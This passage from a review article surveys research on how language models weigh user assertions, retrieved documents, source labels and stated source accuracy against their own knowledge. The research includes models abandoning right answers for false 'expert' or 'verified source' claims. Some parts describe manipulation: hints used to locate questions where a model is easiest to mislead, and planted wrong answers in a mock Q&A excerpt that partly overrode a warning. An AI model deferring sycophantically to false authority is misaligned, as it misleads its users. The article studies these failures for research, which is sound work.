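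Instructions also affected the results. The standard prompt told the models to use the retrieved text to answer. When Wu and colleagues instead invited GPT-4 to use its own judgement, it followed the document less often, and its confidence had a larger effect on whether it did. Under the standard prompt, then, the models may sometimes have followed a document because they were instructed to, rather than because they judged it more reliable than their own knowledge.

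### A document, a user and the model itself

A chat assistant often has to weigh a user's stated belief against search results that may contradict it. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models in this situation. The models were from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen3 families, which date from 2024 and 2025. They answered 1,221 common-sense questions and 1,319 school mathematics problems, all multiple choice.

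Each model answered every question in 13 versions. One version had no outside assertion. Four had one assertion, either right or wrong, from either the user or a document. The other eight had an assertion from each source, covering every combination of right and wrong in both orders. Each false assertion gave the model's own answer if that was wrong, and otherwise the wrong option to which the model had assigned the highest probability. This made the false assertions harder to reject than randomly chosen wrong options.

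The researchers used two styles of wording. For a question about where revolving doors serve as a security measure, the direct style was "The answer is bank, I assume" for the user and "The answer is bank, documents say" for the document. The contextual style put the answer in a full sentence about revolving doors that ended with "from what I recall" or "according to recent findings".

To compare the three sources, Li, Chu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a right final answer:

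log-odds = b₀ + b₁P + d₁U + b₂UV + d₂D + b₃DW

P is 1 if the model's answer without assertions was right, and 0 otherwise. U is 1 if the user makes an assertion, and V is 1 if that assertion is right. D and W are the same for a document. A correct user assertion therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(d₁ + b₂), and a correct document assertion by e^(d₂ + b₃). On the common-sense questions, GPT-4o's odds of a right answer rose by a factor of about 70 if it already knew the answer, 7.9 if the user gave the right answer and 10.5 if a document did. The ratio of the user's factor to the document's is 0.75, and a ratio below 1 means the document had more influence.

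The ratio was below 1, indicating a preference for documents, in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The average was 0.895, so the preference was typically mild, but individual ratios ranged from 0.43 to 1.55. The preference also depended on the wording, with an average ratio of about 0.85 for direct assertions. For contextual assertions, the average was 0.97 for common sense and 0.99 for mathematics, which is close to no preference.

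One possible reason is that the direct style made the user sound unsure. "I assume" is weaker than "documents say", and a listener should give less weight to a speaker who hedges. But hedging cannot be the whole explanation, because the user's verbs on the mathematics problems were mostly firmer, such as "calculate" and "determine", and the ratio for direct assertions was still 0.84. Li, Chu and colleagues suggest that a natural sentence about the question is persuasive enough to obscure who said it.

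The order of the assertions had a larger effect than their source. On the common-sense questions, when the document came first and the user's assertion was next to the question, the user's median share of the total influence was 29.1% and the document's was 21.7%. When the order was reversed, the user's share was 19.9% and the document's was 35.8%. Models gave more weight to whichever assertion came last, although its position is not evidence of its reliability.

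Post-training, which turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant, lowered the average ratio from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. On average, Llama models favoured users before post-training and documents after it. Qwen3 models favoured documents slightly more when they reasoned before answering. The researchers suggest that post-training may reward reliance on authoritative sources, but they did not test this.

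Models preferred documents but often accepted false ones. On average, they kept a right answer against a false assertion 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the source and question set, and accepted a correction 78% to 90% of the time. Li, Chu and colleagues call a model selective if both rates are at least 50%, and impressionable if only the correction rate is. Between 67% and 96% of the models were impressionable. Post-training helped most on mathematics, where models kept right answers 42% of the time, up from 16%, but accepted corrections 77% of the time, down from 83%. It made almost no difference on common-sense questions.

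False assertions do more harm than the final answers show. On the common-sense questions, they lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 7.3 bits, a factor of about 160. Correct assertions raised it by only about 2 bits, partly because the probability was often already high. When the user and the document contradicted each other, their effects largely cancelled out, as they should when two sources are equally reliable.

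However, calling a model "impressionable" implies that it had grounds for resisting. The prompts contained no evidence about whether the user or the document was reliable, so the model could judge an assertion only by its own knowledge. A model that assumes most documents are accurate may be right to abandon an uncertain answer, though abandoning a well-founded one is harder to defend.

### Training models to discriminate

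Li, Chu and colleagues then tried to improve this behaviour by training Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on further questions from the same two sets. They trained one group of models only on questions without assertions. In the other group's training data, 30% of the examples had no assertion and the rest covered the twelve versions with assertions, both right and wrong. The table gives averages over both question sets.

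| Model and training | Adopts a correct answer when its own was wrong | Abandons a right answer after a false assertion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 86% | 75% | 11 |
| Llama 3 8B, questions only | 79% | 62% | 17 |
| Llama 3 8B, mixed | 65% | 41% | 24 |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 92% | 82% | 10 |
| Qwen3 8B, questions only | 88% | 69% | 19 |
| Qwen3 8B, mixed | 65% | 33% | 32 |

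Mixed training made both models selective by the researchers' definition. The difference column shows that they did improve, but by less than the label "selective" suggests, because they also became much less willing to accept corrections. Questions without assertions produced about half of the improvement, or slightly less, probably because a model that knows the subject better has more reason to keep its answer.

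The training did little harm to general ability. Scores on two standard tests, MMLU-Pro and difficult problems from MATH, changed by between −0.9 and +2.1 percentage points. But the training and test assertions used the same templates, so it is unclear whether the models would discriminate as well between real web pages.

A plain instruction to use only its own knowledge also helped Qwen3 8B, in its reasoning mode, to keep right answers 56.5% of the time instead of 45.3%. The model still accepted corrections just as often, which improved its accuracy but also means that it did not fully follow the instruction. GPT-5.2 also did not fully follow such an instruction in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

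### When the user supplies a passage

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, reached the opposite conclusion about users and documents. They took reading questions based on Wikipedia, made a copy of each passage with a different answer, and had a language model reword one version. They then put one passage in the user's message and the other in a section labelled as retrieved from a database. They tested GPT-3.5, Gemma, two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, all older models.

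Every model made more mistakes when the user's passage was false than when the database's passage was. GPT-3.5 was wrong 11.6% of the time in the first case and 5.4% in the second. For Vicuna, the figures were 32.8% and 9.7%. The researchers call this authority bias, by analogy with people who defer to an authority figure.

| | Li, Chu and colleagues | Li, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the user provides | A sentence stating a belief or experience | A full passage, with a request to read it |
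| What the other source provides | A matching sentence credited to documents | A full passage labelled as retrieved |
| Questions | Common sense and mathematics | Reading comprehension |
| Main instruction | Answer with a letter | Answer only from the text provided |
| Place of the user's text | Before or after the document's | After the database's and next to the question, in the main test |

Differences between the models probably explain little of the gap between the two studies' results, because both studies included Llama 3 8B. Li, Guo and colleagues found that this model was wrong 21.5% of the time when the user's passage was false and 6.1% of the time when the database's passage was false. In the 27-model study, the post-trained version slightly favoured users on common sense (a ratio of 1.09) but clearly favoured documents on mathematics (0.65). The version without post-training favoured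 users on both common sense (1.28) and mathematics (1.20). The two studies' measures are not directly comparable, but neither version shows a consistent preference for users as large as the threefold difference in error rates.

Position probably explains part of the disagreement. Li, Guo and colleagues repeated their main test with the user's input first and concluded that order was not important. But in their results, the average gap between the two error rates across the six models fell from 14.3 to 8.1 percentage points, and Vicuna's gap almost disappeared. The question seems to have moved with the user's passage, which would have kept the two next to each other.

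The request itself is probably the main reason for what remains. The user's message asked the model to read the following paragraphs and answer a question. A person given that request would normally answer from those paragraphs, even with a second text at hand. In the 27-model study, the user only expressed a view. The model may therefore have chosen the user's passage because it was following the request, not because it treated users as more reliable than databases. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to present the same passage as coming from the user or the database, with and without the request to read it, and independently vary its distance from the question.

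The models in the 2025 study were also poor at telling which passage was false. When the prompt named both sources and asked which was more credible, they chose correctly 49% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Given only the true passage, they answered about 88% to 94% of the questions correctly. Asking them to reason about credibility first made them less vulnerable to false passages from users but more vulnerable to those from the database. Checking the conflicting facts with a web search worked better. It reduced Llama 3 8B's gap from 15.4 to 5.3 percentage points by giving the model evidence that neither passage contained.

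### Why benchmarks reward opposite behaviour

A question about the altered passage on the First World War has two defensible answers. Taiwan is correct on a test of faithfulness, which measures whether an answer follows the text, while Germany is correct on a test of resistance to misinformation. A model that always follows its context would score 100% on the first test and zero on the second, and a model that always ignores its context would do the reverse, so neither score shows whether a model can judge a source.

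The two goals also diverge in newer models. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, a 2026 study, scores each answer for accuracy and for the share of its claims that the supplied evidence supports. A model given both true and false evidence can support every claim it makes and still answer incorrectly. When some of the evidence was misinformation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.9% for support but only 38.6% for accuracy, while GPT-5 scored 83.2% for support and 61.5% for accuracy.

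Methods that make a model's answers more faithful to a passage can also make them less accurate. Huang discusses context-aware decoding, which compares the probability of each possible next word with and without the passage, and favours the words that the passage made more likely. This helps when a model overlooks a correct date in the passage, but if the date is wrong, it makes the model more likely to repeat the error.

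### Telling a justified switch from suggestibility

A model that changes its answer after reading a document may have weighed good evidence, or it may simply repeat whatever it read last. Telling these apart requires comparing many cases to see whether the model switches more often when the evidence is stronger. A suggestible model switches about equally often however strong the evidence is.

A test therefore has to record the model's answer and confidence before showing it any claim, and measure how stable that answer is. When Xie and colleagues showed models a passage that the models had written to support their own answers, the models still changed between 2% and 17% of their answers about well-known and obscure entities. Without a stability check, a test would count such changes as persuasion.

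Some of the claims should be true and others false, with matching wording, both for questions the model knows and for questions it gets wrong. Huang recommends adding passages that do not contain the answer, since a model that changes its answer after reading one is not responding to evidence for a new answer. The instructions must make clear whether the question is about the passage or about the world. The position of each claim should also vary, so that an order effect is not mistaken for trust.

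Even a test with all these parts would measure only whether a model can judge claims using its existing knowledge, which doesn't help when it has no knowledge of the subject and every answer seems equally plausible. To test trust in the source, researchers have to keep the claim the same and change the evidence about who made it, as the experiments with children did. A model that responds correctly to this evidence should switch to the source's answer more often when the source has a better record or better access to the facts.

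## Names, institutions and expertise as cues

A date of birth is more believable on a page from a civil registry than in a stranger's social media post. Two large experiments from 2026 seem to conflict about how much such source labels matter to language models. In one, 13 models ranked kinds of source in nearly the same order, while in the other, 13 models barely distinguished reliable news sites from unreliable ones.

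### Invented registries and newspapers

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used fictional facts and sources, so the models could not have learned about them in training. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date or a building's capacity, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. When the prompt named no source, models chose the altered details 49% to 54% of the time, so these were about as plausible as the originals.

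The sources were government agencies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, newspapers, private people with common names, and social media users such as @AthleticStub3286. Each prompt contained two tables. One might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model had to answer A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability of each letter, first without sources and then with them. The difference is the source preference:

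source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when the tables are shown without sources. If that probability rises to 80% when table A comes from the registry and table B from a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 30 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this preference over all the pairs. They showed each pair in both orders because many models favoured the first or second table regardless of its content.

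Researchers tested 13 open models from 2024 and 2025 in the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All of them favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 ranked government agencies and newspapers above private people and social media users. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second and individuals last. This order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the answer letters or drew less attention to the sources.

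A model's ranking of sources can be stable even when its preferences are weak. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, favoured a government agency over an unnamed source by 29.6 points, but over a social media user by only 3.4. If the model otherwise found both versions equally likely, 3.4 points would raise the government's version to 53.4%. If government registries were right about birth dates 95% of the time and social media users 70%, Bayes' rule would give the government's version 89%. Those two accuracies are assumptions, but 53.4% would be correct only if the sources were almost equally accurate.

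Schuster and colleagues also compared sources of the same kind. All the models tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers presented the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models were not simply favouring larger numbers. Personal details had weak effects, with most models favouring people with academic titles, older people and women. The human studies that the researchers cite, by contrast, found that people rate men as more credible.

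Without sources, nothing in the prompt favoured either table, so the best response was that the question had no answer. When the researchers offered that option, only one of the 13 models gave it more than half the probability. Adding sources made little difference to how often most models chose it, and 11 models still ranked the sources in the usual order.

The researchers also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without showing any claims. Across 15 comparisons and 13 models, these ratings agreed with the models' behaviour in 139 of 195 cases and were usually more extreme. In 38 cases, the model rated one source as more credible but sided with the other. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B rated older people as more credible but sided with younger people when two tables conflicted. A model's rating of a source is therefore an imperfect guide to how it will use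 that source. Repeating a claim from a social media user could also overturn the models' preference for government.

### Real news sites

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used real websites instead. Their benchmark, Learn2Discern, includes 132 news sites, with 22 for each combination of three popularity levels and two reliability levels. Because of this balance, a site's popularity is a poor predictor of its reliability within the benchmark. The reliability scores combine several published ratings of news sites, and the popularity scores measure how other websites link to each site.

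The questions all have numerical answers. They include trivia, search queries, American opinion polls and national statistics, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. The model first answers without help. The researchers then show it a figure attributed to one of the sites and ask it again. The figure is either the true value or a third, half, double or triple that value. The researchers ran about 670,000 trials with 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.

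They measured how far each model moved from its first answer and compared this with the site's reliability and the accuracy of its claim. For accuracy, they calculated how much closer the claim was to the truth than the model's first answer:

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

| Measure | What it compares | Score with no discernment | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source discernment | Correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability | 0 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
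| Reliability propensity | How often the more reliable of two sites causes the larger change, for the same question and claim | 0.50 | 0.51 to 0.52 |
| Truth discernment | Correlation between the size of the change and the improvement | 0 | −0.25 to 0.22 |
| Correct defence | Share of right first answers that the model keeps after a false claim | None | 0.53 to 0.92 |

The correlations can run from −1 to 1, so the models' source discernment was close to zero. The overall correlation was 0.03 for reliability and only slightly higher, at 0.07, for popularity. Relying on popularity might be reasonable in ordinary use if popular sites were more accurate on average, but the benchmark removes most of that connection.

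GPT-5 kept 92% of its right answers when a site contradicted them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 53%. A model that ignored every site would keep 100%, so this score alone does not show good judgement about sources. GPT-5 also had the highest truth discernment, at 0.22, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest, at −0.25, which means it tended to change its answer more when the site's claim was worse than its original answer. But GPT-5's source discernment was only 0.03, below GPT-4o's 0.06. In general, larger and newer models were better at keeping right answers and recognising good claims, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

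The correlation used to measure source discernment mixes questions whose answers are on very different scales, which could hide a real effect. But reliability propensity, which holds the question and claim constant, was also close to chance. The models may also have discounted the claims as hearsay, because the prompt only reported what a site had said. To test this, Ashkinaze and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini that they had found the claim in a web search. Source discernment didn't change significantly in either model.

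### Bad ratings or unused ratings

A model might fail to favour reliable sites because it lacks information about which sites are reliable, or because it has that information but does not use it. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted models to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1, and then to change their answer more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones.

The models' ratings correlated with the published scores at 0.41, so they were partly accurate but often wrong. Under this prompt, the size of the models' changes correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.089 with the published scores. The models therefore both misjudged many sites and followed their own ratings only loosely.

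The 0.46 figure may be too high, because the models gave their rating after seeing the claim, in the same response as their final answer. An implausible claim could have both lowered the rating and made the model less willing to change its answer, even if the site's name had no influence. Collecting the ratings before showing the claim, as Schuster and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

Asking for a rating still helped, since source discernment rose from about 0.03 to 0.089. Other prompts improved other measures:

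- When the prompt asked models to check whether their first answer was right, they kept more right answers.
- Step-by-step reasoning improved two of the measures related to truth.
- Instructions for Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but models changed their answers too much and abandoned more right ones.

Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend such instructions, which are easy to add, as an improvement for systems that search the web. But even 0.089 is a very weak connection between a site's reliability and its influence.

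### Why the two experiments differ

In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, the name of a source shows what kind of source it is. "Civil Registry" suggests an official record even to a reader who has never heard of Silverbine Heights. The sites in Learn2Discern are all news sites, so the model has to know something about each one to tell them apart. The results for popularity fit this explanation. Models consistently followed popularity when the prompt gave circulation figures or follower counts, but popularity had little influence when they had to know already how popular a site was.

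Lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because models do distinguish individual outlets in other tasks. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. The larger models consistently favoured some outlets, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on the ranking. A question about journalistic standards invites a judgement about the outlet, unlike a question about teachers in Angola. Models may know which outlets have a good reputation without using this knowledge to answer factual questions.

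The models' prior answers also matter. Nobody can know Sarah Kim's date of birth, so the source is the only evidence. In Learn2Discern, however, the model has already answered with a number. If it is confident and right, it should keep that number whichever site contradicts it, and such trials lower the measured source discernment. Comparing questions a model answers confidently with questions it guesses at would show how much of the difference this explains.

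Finally, the experiments measure different things. Schuster and colleagues put two sources side by side, while Ashkinaze and colleagues presented one at a time. Three-year-olds showed a similar contrast, preferring the more accurate of two informants but continuing to believe a lone adult who misled them about a sticker. The calculations also differ in sensitivity. An average over thousands of pairs can reveal a preference as small as Gemma-3-4B's 3.4 points, but a preference that small may produce almost no correlation when many other things affect the answer.

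The two findings are therefore compatible. Models recognise broad kinds of source and favour institutions when they have no other basis for choosing, but they make little use of what they have learned about particular outlets when they already have an answer. A stronger test would attribute invented facts to real news sites, sometimes in pairs and sometimes one at a time.

### Brands and credentials

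An assistant that searches the web also chooses what to show its user. Khan and colleagues studied this kind of choice with news outlets, academic journals and online shops. They tested mostly small models, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4.

Models often preferred sources that suited the topic. They chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics, but 19% of the time for computer vision. They chose the electronics shop BestBuy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. A fixed ranking by prestige would not produce these differences, although a few prestigious journals ranked highly in every field.

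Other preferences were harder to justify. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the prompt gave its name, but only 53% when the prompt gave its X handle. Some models treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave it in years or as a founding date. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but favoured those with more followers when it chose between stories. But the models always preferred a higher h5-index, which measures how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers.

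These preferences can also look like political bias. Khan and colleagues tested models on articles from AllSides, a website that collects left-wing, centrist and right-wing coverage of the same events. The models' choices depended largely on the outlet and less on the content. A preference for left-leaning articles may therefore reflect their outlets' reputations. Telling the models to ignore the source mostly didn't work, so a developer who wants them to choose by content alone may have to hide the outlet's name.

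### Experts, friends and other models

Labels often describe a source's expertise without naming the source. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions along with the unanimous answer of one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models. The models were Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The questions covered reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement, with 300 for each task. The answers attributed to these sources were right about half the time.

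The table shows how often models followed nine sources that were all wrong. The second column gives the models' error rates when they saw no reported answers, because a model that would have been wrong anyway could match the sources by coincidence.

| Task | Errors without reported answers | Followed nine wrong models | Followed nine wrong experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
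| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Friends had about the same influence as other models. When one expert and one model disagreed, the four models seldom changed their original answers. When they did, they moved towards the expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the task. When a friend replaced the expert, they moved towards the friend in only 28% to 40% of cases.

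Bajaj and Tiganj point out that the experts in their experiment were no more accurate than the friends. But a model answering one question at a time could not discover this, and the word "expert" is ordinarily a reason to give an answer more weight. Whether the models gave it too much weight depends on how accurate an expert should be. On the reading questions, nine wrong experts shifted Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds towards their answer by an average of 7.97. That shift would be justified if the nine were independent and each were 71% accurate, which is a reasonable accuracy to expect of experts. The same calculation gives 60% when the sources were nine other models and 56% when they were nine friends. If the nine experts had copied one another, their agreement would count as only one opinion, and a shift of 7.97 would be far too large.

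Other experiments found that influence grows with authority. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters medical questions with wrong hints from people with different levels of authority. Hints from people with more authority had more influence, and reasoning before answering only partly reversed the effect. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports a similar pattern and finds that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others. When a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong answer, one reasoning model even became more confident in its response.

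Newer models can be just as deferential. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on trivia questions. They added a note that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In seven models, the note changed 45% to 88% of the answers that had been right. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. In the open models, a hedged suggestion had less effect than the "verified" note, which suggests that the wording mattered as well as the presence of another answer.

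In most models, the note also had more effect than a user who claimed to be an expert and was "pretty sure" of the same answer. This comparison does not isolate the identity of the source, because the user expressed some doubt while the word "verified" in the note implied that somebody had checked the answer. A model that believed this would have good reason to adopt the answer, but its only evidence of a check was the word itself.

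### When deference is warranted

Schuster and colleagues say that trusting institutions is generally good, but that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They cite a 1951 experiment by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A model that always ranked newspapers above individuals would have chosen *Pravda*. Schuster and colleagues add that lobbyists can capture an institution, and that people with little power may know things about their own situation that official accounts leave out.

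An institution deserves more weight when it has better access to the fact in question or better ways of catching errors. A civil registry has both advantages for a date of birth because it holds the original record. It has no such advantage in judging whether its clerks treat applicants fairly, and an applicant's own account may be better evidence there. The word "government" alone does not distinguish these cases, so the model also has to consider how the institution would know.

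How much more weight the institution deserves depends on how much more accurate it is than the alternative. Schuster and colleagues could not measure this because they used fictional registries and newspapers. Their experiment can show that models trust registries more than strangers, but not whether they do so by the right amount. The ratings in Learn2Discern are better for judging this, although they describe a whole site rather than its accuracy on a particular question.

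The label also has to be genuine. Models favoured the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights because of its name, but anyone can put such a name on a web page. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this by imitating the names of trusted brands. The software that retrieves a page has its web address, which is harder to fake than a name in the text. If the software passes that address to the model separately from the page, the model has some evidence of who published the claim before it decides how far to trust the publisher.

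## Sources described as unreliable

A title such as "professor" is indirect evidence of accuracy, and a model has to estimate how much weight to give it. A prompt can instead state how often the source is right. If the model accepts that figure, the likelihood ratio determines how much the source's endorsement of a claim should change the model's confidence in that claim.

Guo and colleagues tested in detail how small open models that reason before they answer treat sources described as unreliable. They began with sources whose accuracy the models weren't told, as a baseline for the tests that stated an accuracy figure.

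### A professor, a friend and a dog

The researchers tested Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B on 800 four-option questions each from MMLU, a standard test of school and university subjects. For each question they picked one option, right or wrong, so that the model's prior probabilities for the chosen options covered the whole range from 0 to 1. They then added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C). What do you think?" In other versions, "my friend" or "my dog" replaced the professor. They sampled 500 answers per question and condition from Qwen and Gemma, and 200 from SmolLM3.

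All three sources shifted all three models toward the hinted option. The professor raised that option's log-odds by an average of 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. The dog raised them by 2.40 and 2.08, and the friend had almost the same effect. By the likelihood-ratio formula, Qwen's shifts would be correct for a professor who is right 94% of the time and a dog that is right 79% of the time. One of Qwen's reasoning traces includes the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition." A user who credits a guess to her dog may be joking about a guess of her own, which would explain why dogs and friends had similar effects. Even so, nothing in the prompt suggests that her guesses are 79% accurate.

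### The same shift from different starting points

The average shift was about the same whether the model had first given the option a probability of 10% or 90%. Suppose Qwen gives options A to D probabilities of 10%, 60%, 20% and 10%, and the dog endorses A. Adding 2.40 to A's log-odds multiplies its odds by about 11, from 0.11 to 1.22, which raises its probability to 55%. The other options fall to 30%, 10% and 5%, keeping the same proportions to one another. The same shift would raise A from 50% to 92%, or from 80% to 98%.

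When a separate shift was fitted to each question and source, this rule accounted for 95% to 99% of the difference between the hinted and unhinted answers, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Bayes' rule also prescribes a constant shift, so only the size of the shift is wrong.

The shift was constant only on average, and individual questions differed widely. The friend and the dog mostly moved a model a lot on the same questions, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. The professor's effects correlated with theirs at 0.75 to 0.83. Guo and colleagues could predict a model's response to one source from its responses to the other two, with a third to a quarter of the error from using the source's average effect alone. How far a hint moves a model therefore depends heavily on the question and the option. A listener might expect a professor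 to know more about some questions than others, but has no reason to expect the same pattern from a dog.

### Stated accuracy

For the main test, the researchers replaced these characters with an "independent predictor" and stated its accuracy in the prompt. They also stated that when the predictor was wrong, it was equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options, so the likelihood-ratio formula applied exactly. The table shows each model's average change in log-odds on 200 questions.

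| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Gemma 4-E2B | Qwen 3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Minus infinity | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |
| 100% | Plus infinity | +2.10 | +4.41 |

Without a hint, both models chose the listed options about 49% of the time. When a predictor with chance accuracy endorsed those options, Gemma chose them 72% of the time and Qwen 85%. When the predictor was never right, Gemma still chose them 73% of the time and Qwen 79%, even though its endorsement meant the options were wrong.

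Qwen's shift is almost exactly correct at a stated accuracy of 95%, so a test using only sources described as accurate would have made Qwen look well calibrated. Between stated accuracies of 5% and 95%, the correct shift rises by 5.89, but Qwen's rose by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40.

Both models can lower the probability of an option when a source directly rejects it. When the professor thought that the answer was *not* C, the log-odds of C fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. An endorsement of C from a predictor with 0% accuracy is stronger evidence against C, but the model has to infer that from the number. The failure at 25% accuracy is harder to explain, since the model only had to ignore the prediction.

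### Malicious sources and warnings

Stated bad intentions reduced the hint's effect more than stated low accuracy did. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift was only 0.44 in both models. The shift was still positive, but the prompt is ambiguous because it reports what the actor *thinks*, and a liar's private opinion may be right. In some reasoning traces, the models treated the hint as an instruction to choose the hinted option, while in others they rejected that option because of the actor's intent.

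The questions on which ordinary hints worked best were also more vulnerable to the malicious hint. Guo and colleagues looked at hints towards wrong options and selected the 20% of questions on which the friend's hint had influenced Qwen most. On these questions, the malicious hint raised the probability of the wrong option by 19 percentage points, compared with 6 on a random selection. An attacker could therefore use harmless-looking hints to find the questions on which a model is easiest to mislead.

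The researchers also placed the professor's or dog's opinion in a mock excerpt from a question-and-answer website, almost always in support of a wrong option. For Gemma, this raised the effect of the dog's opinion from 1.91 to 3.18. They then added a warning, outside the excerpt, that the text was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its suggested answer. The warning reduced the shifts by 1.0 to 2.0, but they still ranged from 0.99 to 2.06. A model that obeyed the warning would have shown no shift, whereas a shift of 2.06 multiplies the odds of the wrong option by almost eight.

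### Could reward training cause this?

Guo and colleagues propose that the pattern could come from reward training, in which a model is rewarded for preferred answers and penalised for moving too far from its original behaviour. They cite evidence that human ratings can reward agreement over truthfulness. If a model receives a reward R whenever it chooses the hinted option, and the penalty has weight β, the best strategy is to add R/β to that option's log-odds, whatever they were before and whoever gave the hint.

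This result compares the model before and after training on the same hinted question, whereas the experiments compared a trained model's answers with and without the hint. The researchers connect the two with an identity:

final response = A + B − C

A is the shift that the hint caused before training. B is how much training added to the option's log-odds when the hint was present, and C is how much it added, as a side effect, when there was no hint. Suppose an option starts with log-odds of −1.0 without the hint and −0.5 with it, so A is 0.5. If training raises the log-odds to 1.2 with the hint and −0.7 without it, then B is 1.7, C is 0.3 and the final response to the hint is 1.9.

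The researchers did not have the developers' training checkpoints for the real models, so they measured these quantities in a tiny transformer with 800 artificial questions. The transformer first learned how much to rely on two sources, a weak one whose hints were no better than chance and a strong one that was right about 47.5% of the time. The researchers then rewarded it equally for following either source. It began to follow the weak source, though the strong one still had a larger effect. As in the language models, the average shift was roughly constant over the middle range of probabilities.

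The model's responses to the two sources also correlated at about 0.8. Much of this correlation came from C, which both sources share because the unhinted question is the same. Removing the effect of C lowered the correlation to 0.32. Training can therefore produce shared susceptibility, even if the questions did not differ in this way beforehand.

The experiment shows that an indiscriminate reward is enough to make a model follow a source it had learned to ignore, but not that Qwen or Gemma came to follow dogs this way. The researchers built in the reward for following hints and chose which stage of training to analyse because its curves resembled those of the language models, so the resemblance is weak evidence. The tiny transformer also learned each source's reliability from training data and never had to interpret a sentence giving a source's accuracy as 25%. Real models with about two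 billion parameters may simply be bad at using such sentences. Testing a real model before and after reward training would help separate these explanations.

### Larger models

If small models fail because they can't use the stated figure, larger ones should do better, and some do. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested four larger models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, with extended reasoning turned off where possible. The prompt attributed a wrong option to a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, or to "a subject expert" with no figure. The table shows how often each model switched from a right answer to that option.

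| Model | 20% accurate | 50% accurate | 90% accurate | Subject expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Gemma and Claude responded strongly to a source's stated accuracy, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly did. GPT-5.4 seldom switched answers, but it treated a source with 90% accuracy much like one with 20%, so its low switching rate is not evidence of good judgement. Some of its switches may also have been random, since Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often models moved to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence. The word "expert" influenced all four models more than a stated accuracy of 90%.

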